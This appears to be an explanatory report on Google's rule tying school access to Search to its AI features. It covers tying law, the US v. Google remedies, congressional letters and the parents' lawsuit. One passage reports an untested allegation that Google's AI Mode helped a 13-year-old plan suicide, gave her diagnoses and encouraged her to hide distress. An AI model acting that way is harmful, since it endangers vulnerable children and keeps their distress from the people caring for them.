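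### Commercial exploitation

Exploitation is harder to show. Article 32 of the Convention mainly covers child labour, and Article 36 covers other exploitation that harms a child's welfare. Google's advertising restrictions rule out one of the most obvious forms, which is profiling schoolchildren and selling advertisers access to them.

Google still benefits commercially when students use Search. Students may become lifelong customers, and Google's terms for additional services let it use their information to develop new products, subject to its promise about training generative AI. Google had both benefits before the November rule and would keep them if Search had no AI. The bundling adds to them because students whose schools wanted only the links will also get used to Google's AI and show the company how children use it.

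That gives Google a business interest in the arrangement, but a company can profit from a school product without exploiting the students who use it. Google could better answer the charge of exploitation if it stopped using students' searches to develop new products. Its terms for Docs already limit its use of students' writing to providing, securing and monitoring the core services.

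## Is the bundling lawful, and who could stop it?

Google's rule is probably lawful under US antitrust law, though critics could make a reasonable case against it. Most opponents have tried other approaches. Members of Congress have written letters and asked for federal investigations, and parents have sued over what they call defective products and civil rights violations. None of this is likely to produce a binding order before the rule takes effect in early 2027.

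### What the law on tying forbids

In antitrust law, a seller ties two products when it supplies one only to customers who also take the other. Most ties are harmless, such as selling shoes with laces. Courts object when a seller uses its power over one product to get customers to take a second one that they might have preferred to get elsewhere.

A plaintiff who challenges a tie under the Sherman Act of 1890 generally has to show that:

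- the two things are separate products
- the seller supplies the one that customers want (the tying product) only with the other (the tied product)
- the seller has market power in the tying product, so customers can't easily get a good substitute
- the tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the tied product

The leading case is *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist, wanted to work at a hospital near New Orleans that had an exclusive contract with an anesthesiology firm, so patients who had surgery there had to use that firm's anesthesiologists. The Court decided that anesthesia was a separate product from the hospital's other services, even though surgery is useless without it, because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist. But Hyde lost because about 70% of patients in the area went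 to other hospitals, which left this one with too little market power to force patients to accept the firm's anesthesiologists.

Five of the nine justices kept the strict "per se" rule for tying. Under that rule, a court rules a tie illegal if it meets the conditions, without asking whether the tie did more harm than good.

In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply that rule to Microsoft, which had made computer manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, if they wanted Windows. The judges thought the test in *Jefferson Parish* was unfair to new combinations of software because it relies on past customer demand. When a company first builds a feature into its software, people have usually been getting that feature somewhere else, so it looks like a separate product even if the combination is better for everyone. The judges also had little experience with such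 software and worried that a near-automatic ban would discourage improvements.

They sent the tying claim back to a lower court to decide under the "rule of reason", which requires a plaintiff to show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. The government then dropped the claim, so no court decided whether the tie was illegal under that test.

Microsoft did lose on a different charge, that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Among other things, it had left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs and mixed the browser's code with the operating system's, so that deleting the browser could damage Windows. The appeals court held that Microsoft had failed to justify either step. Google's critics can use this case too, because they also complain about a missing off switch.

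### Would Google's rule count as illegal tying?

#### Are Search and its AI features separate products?

Critics have good evidence that people want Search and AI separately. Districts are asking Google for Search without AI, and many people use chatbots without going through a search engine. Google also kept AI Overviews from teenagers until 2025. Under *Jefferson Parish*, that demand matters more than how hard it would be for Google to separate the two.

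Google can reply that an AI Overview is just a new way of presenting search results. Users don't look for another company to summarise Google's results at the top of Google's page. Other search engines also include AI answers, which suggests that combining them with search makes sense even for companies without a monopoly, though DuckDuckGo and Brave let users turn the answers off. Google might also cite the publishers' lawsuits over AI Overviews that, according to former Google employee Tracy Pizzo, failed because the judge saw a single integrated product.

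AI Mode looks more like a separate product than AI Overviews do, because it competes directly with chatbots such as ChatGPT. A court could reasonably decide that Google ties AI Mode to Search but that AI Overviews are part of Search.

Even then, Google would ask for the more lenient test from the Microsoft case. That test covered software platforms on which other companies build programs, and Search isn't obviously one. But the judges' worry about discouraging new features applies well to Search, so a court would probably weigh the bundling's benefits against its harms. Google could lose under any test. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally tied two of its advertising products, an exchange where publishers sell ad space and the software they use to manage it.

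#### Does Google supply one only with the other?

The bundling itself is the easiest part for a plaintiff to prove because Google openly acknowledges it. An Alphabet spokesperson told CBS News that the company can't provide Search to schools without its AI services, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026).

However, a lawsuit that accused Google of tying the Gemini chatbot to Search would fail on the facts, because schools can refuse the chatbot.

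#### Does Google have market power over schools?

Google handled nearly 90% of general web searches in the United States in 2020, and a federal judge has found that it has a monopoly. That would be strong evidence for any plaintiff.

Google's best reply is that a school district differs from an ordinary user. The judge relied heavily on evidence that most people never change the default search engine on their phone or browser. The Los Angeles district says it could change the default for every student overnight. A court that looked only at schools might find that Google has much less power over them than over the public.

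Google is withholding Search, so its dominance in laptops and classroom software would not be enough by itself. A plaintiff would have to show that a district's dependence on Chromebooks or Classroom also makes it hard to leave Search.

#### Does it matter that schools pay nothing?

Google doesn't charge schools for Search or the AI in it, but that probably wouldn't end a tying case, even though courts usually describe a tie as a condition on a sale. The judge who found that Google had a search monopoly accepted that there was a market for a free service, because search engines compete for users on quality and earn money from advertisers. Microsoft also faced a tying claim over Internet Explorer, which it didn't charge for separately.

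The lack of a price makes harm harder to prove. In an ordinary tying case, a customer can show that it paid for something it didn't want, but a school district would have to argue that it got a worse service, less privacy or fewer choices.

#### Does the rule hurt competition in AI?

The critics' case is weakest here. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Supreme Court explained that a tie doesn't harm competition when it makes buyers take a product they wouldn't have bought from anyone, because no rival loses a sale.

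That describes many of the districts that object most strongly. Los Angeles wants its students to use no generative AI, whether from Google or another company. Tying law therefore mostly doesn't cover the unions' main complaint, that schools must accept AI they don't want.

A district that preferred another company's AI would have a better claim, and so would the company that hoped to supply it. Representatives Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal argued along these lines in a letter quoted by the Associated Press, accusing Google of using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" that offer AI tutoring. They described Google as forcing Guided Learning into Classroom, but Gemini will be off there until an administrator turns it on, so their argument works better for Search.

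Even there, Google doesn't stop a school from using other AI tools. A district could turn on Search and give its students Khan Academy's tutor as well. The rival would worry that students who already have an answer from Google won't bother to open another program. A court would want evidence that this happens often enough to matter.

A second theory is that Google is protecting its search monopoly by making sure that students meet AI inside Search first. This is closer to the charge that Microsoft lost, because chatbots threaten Google's search business much as browsers once threatened Windows. It also seems more promising than a tying claim because it doesn't depend on districts wanting to buy AI. But Microsoft's tactics discouraged computer manufacturers from installing a rival browser, since they would have had to support two. Nothing similar stops a school from offering both Google Search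 and another company's chatbot. Google could also argue that adding AI to Search is ordinary competition with ChatGPT, and that antitrust law is supposed to encourage such competition.

### Does the existing judgment against Google help?

*United States v. Google* began in October 2020, when the Justice Department and a group of states sued over Google's search business. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. The case wasn't about schools or adding AI to Search.

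In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also has to share some of its search data with qualified rivals and sell them search results for a limited time. The judgment is meant to last six years.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to delay the requirements that it share data and search results during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February. The appeals concern the 2024 findings and the 2025 remedies, so they wouldn't decide whether the school rule is legal. But if the monopoly finding were overturned, Google's critics would lose their best evidence of its market power.

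Very little in the judgment seems to cover the school rule. A district that uses Google Search can also use other search engines, so the ban on exclusive contracts doesn't apply. A more relevant term bars Google from licensing one of its apps on the condition that a company put the Gemini app on a device. But schools can refuse the Gemini app, and AI Overviews are part of Search itself.

The judgment might help schools indirectly. If Google has to sell its results to a rival, the rival could build a school search engine that shows Google's links without its AI answers. Startpage already does something like this under its own contract. The rival would still have to consider schools worth serving, since they bring in little advertising money.

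### What have politicians asked for?

#### Before the announcement

Before Google announced the rule, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 21 October. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, reported that they asked nine questions about Google's use of AI in schools, its research into possible harms to children, and its safeguards. The senators were worried that children were coming to depend on AI for schoolwork and emotional support.

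The two senators wanted answers by 2 November, the day Google briefed journalists on its new defaults. The timing suggests that Google was under pressure from Congress as well as from schools, but it doesn't show that the letter caused the change. The senators couldn't have been objecting to the Search rule, because Google hadn't yet announced it.

#### The first reactions

On 3 November Senator Bernie Sanders warned that schools would lose Search if they stopped students from using AI. Google then posted a clarification and said its changes gave schools "more choice, not less" (The Dispute Index, *Is Google forcing AI on schools through its Search policy?*, 2026).

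Google has a point about its separate switches, but Sanders was right about a school that wants no student use of generative AI at all.

Mills (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, joined New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, in accusing Google of using monopoly power to push AI into schools. Her criticism carries some weight because she used to enforce antitrust law, but she no longer has the power to investigate.

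#### Senator Markey's letter

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pichai on 9 November and demanded that Google reverse the policy, according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he also asked whether Google would let schools switch off AI features and chatbots without losing Search, and requested any research on how its AI tools affect students' safety and mental health.

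His question about a separate switch matters more than his demand for a reversal. If Google only cancelled the rule, schools would again have no way to turn off the AI in Search, as was the case in October.

#### The letters of 1 December

Balint, Casar and Jayapal led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google, according to Charles's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026). Semblen's *Google ties student Search access to AI tools* (2026), a digest of press coverage, puts the number at 39, all House Democrats.

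The unions want the Justice Department to find out whether Google is exploiting its dominance in search both to secure a place for its AI and to "shield that monopoly from competitors". That covers both antitrust theories, extending a monopoly into a new market and protecting the old one. They want the FTC to look more widely at how large technology companies affect students, including whether those companies have broken privacy rules or engaged in "unfair or deceptive" practices.

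The FTC's power over unfair practices may suit this dispute better than tying law, because the agency doesn't have to show that a rival lost business. It has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. But Google would say that schools can avoid any injury by leaving Search off, which is now the default.

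In a separate letter to Pichai, Balint, Casar and Jayapal demanded that Google "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability". They also asked what data its education tools collect and how it protects students from mental decline and emotional dependence. New York City Council speaker Julie Menin and council member Shekar Krishnan also wrote to Google, and Krishnan announced that they would hold an oversight hearing, according to Charles.

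### The parents' lawsuit

Eight parents from eight states sued Google on 1 December in the federal court in Marshall, Texas, on behalf of 11 children. They also sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, and DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law say the parents want to represent a class of millions of American families.

#### What the parents want

The parents, who aren't asking for money, want the court to order Gemini's removal from Chromebooks, Google's education software and Search for K-12 students, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*. If the court won't go that far, they want Gemini off by default and turned on only with a parent's verifiable consent.

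Google has already promised to turn the Gemini tools off by default, but administrators can turn them on. Under the parents' proposal, each family would decide, so a teacher could have a class where half the students are allowed to use the AI and half are not. The NEA wants educators, districts and parents all to have a say, which neither arrangement fully provides.

The parents list 11 alternatives to complete removal (Faisal, 2026, *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*). Two bear directly on the November rule: an off switch for the AI features in Search, and an order that Google stop making access to Search depend on accepting AI. Either would largely settle the AFT's complaint about an "all-or-nothing" choice, without taking AI away from districts that want it.

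#### What they have to prove

The complaint contains ten legal claims. Faisal lists seven, and none of them is an antitrust claim:

- violation of parents' constitutional rights
- defective design
- failure to warn
- negligence
- invasion of privacy
- breach of California's law on companion chatbots
- deceptive trade practices, for the students in Texas only

The parents' lawyers accuse Google of using a monopoly in education to coerce schools. The accusation may help them explain why schools didn't protect the children, but it isn't the same as asking a judge to rule that the bundling is illegal tying.

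The suit's constitutional claim looks weak, although Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, calls the suit "a civil rights case". The claim relies on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue those who violate their rights while acting with government authority. Google is a private company, and selling services to public bodies doesn't normally make a company part of the government. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to treat even a private school that got nearly all its money from public sources as a government actor. The parents would probably have to show that Google and the schools acted together, which is awkward because their lawyers also say Google coerced the schools.

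Parents have a constitutional right to direct their children's upbringing, but federal courts have usually held that this right doesn't let them dictate what a public school teaches or how.

The defective-product claims seem stronger. Companies have long argued that software isn't legally a "product", but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims go ahead against Character.AI, the chatbot company. An off switch would also be a natural remedy for a design defect, like a guard on a dangerous saw. The parents would still need to prove that the design harms students, and the research on AI in Search hasn't yet measured its effect on their learning.

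#### The evidence in the complaint

The parents say students can reach Gemini through a dedicated key on Chromebook keyboards, a button in the system tray, and Gmail, Docs and Classroom. They also say administrators struggle to find all the switches, Stanciuc reported. If that's true, it weakens Google's claim that schools are in control, because an administrator can't turn off a feature without finding its switch. Google's new default would help with the Gemini tools it covers, but it may not cover every button.

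The complaint also cites KORA, a test of how safely AI models treat children. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Age doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is slightly older than Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is a little unfair, since Gemini 3 Flash is about a year old and GPT-6 Astra is much newer. The result doesn't show how Google's current models or AI Overviews behave.

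The parents also quote two documents that are less specific to schools. One is DeepMind research that warns of "intellectual deskilling" from AI assistants, and the other is a memo in which Pichai told staff, as Google launched its first chatbot, that "things will go wrong". Both show that people at Google saw risks. A careful company would also record the risks it saw, so a court would care more about what Google did next.

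Google told the Associated Press that it would review the claims. It said its tools are built to "support classroom learning" and that it gives schools control, including the ability to manage access.

#### The separate case about one student

On 4 November another family had sued Google over the AI inside Search. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, a 13-year-old began using AI Mode heavily on her school Chromebook in December 2025. The lawyers say it appeared in Google Search without her looking for a chatbot, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The family alleges that it gave her psychiatric diagnoses, encouraged her to hide her distress and helped her plan her suicide, and that nobody at school or at home received an alert.

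No court has tested these allegations. If they're accurate, they show harm from bundling much more directly than anything in the tying dispute, because the girl reached the chatbot through a search engine her school provided. The Gemini switch wouldn't have removed AI Mode.

Stanciuc suggests that this case helped push Google towards its new defaults, but the family sued a day after Google announced them.

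### Has Google changed the rule?

Google hasn't changed the rule and has said several times that it won't separate Search from AI. It posted its clarification about the chatbot on X the same day as the announcement, LA School Report noted. Two days later, a spokesperson told the technology site Ars Technica that the policy hadn't changed, according to Semblen. That makes Eng's view that Google backtracked under pressure unlikely.

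Google's clarification said that Guided Learning, the guided version of Search, would work through AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to The Dispute Index. If so, the guided version probably keeps both features and changes how they answer schoolwork questions. Districts that hoped it would remove at least one of them may be disappointed.

As of 1 December, Google still said it couldn't remove AI from its search products. It had promised to keep talking to educators and to give schools "more choice, more controls", but had not said whether these might include an AI-free Search.

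### Who could stop it before early 2027?

The parents' lawsuit is the only one of these efforts that could lead to a court order changing Search for every school, but it will probably move too slowly to block the rule before it starts. Google has 21 days to respond after the parents formally deliver the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal delivery. It will almost certainly ask the judge to dismiss the case, which will not reach trial before the rule starts.

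A judge can issue a temporary order long before trial if the parents show that they will probably win and that waiting would do lasting harm. But suspending the rule wouldn't help them, since students would keep getting Search with AI by default. The parents would need an order making Google build or restore an AI-free version. Judges are usually more reluctant to order a company to do something new than to order it to pause.

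Federal investigators are slower still. The Justice Department began looking into Google's search business in 2019, and the remedies came six years later. The department could move faster if it persuaded Mehta that the school rule violates his existing judgment, but the terms of that judgment make this unlikely. The FTC could demand documents from Google within weeks. Those might reveal why Google refused to separate AI from Search, which would be valuable even though it wouldn't change what students see in January. Neither agency has to act on a letter from members of Congress.

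Congress could pass a law, and its committees could force Google to hand over documents, but individual members can only ask. New York's City Council approves the city's budget and can make Google's executives uncomfortable at a hearing, but it can't tell Google how to design a search engine.

States have more practical power. Their attorneys general can bring antitrust cases for their residents, as many did over Search, though those cases also take years. A legislature could instead require any company that supplies schools to include an off switch for generative AI. That could be faster, because many legislatures meet in January and a state acting as a customer doesn't have to prove that Google broke the law. New York may not need a new law. If its privacy rules prevent districts from turning on Search under the new system, Google will have to sign the state's agreement or lose those students.

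Google could act sooner than any of them. It hasn't yet published the detailed settings, and it has already given way to schools over Gemini's defaults. Large school districts are now threatening to leave Search. Semblen reported that New York's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said the city would "explore other search options" if Google didn't reconsider, and that Los Angeles and Chicago were also considering alternatives. A district can leave by January without having to win a lawsuit.
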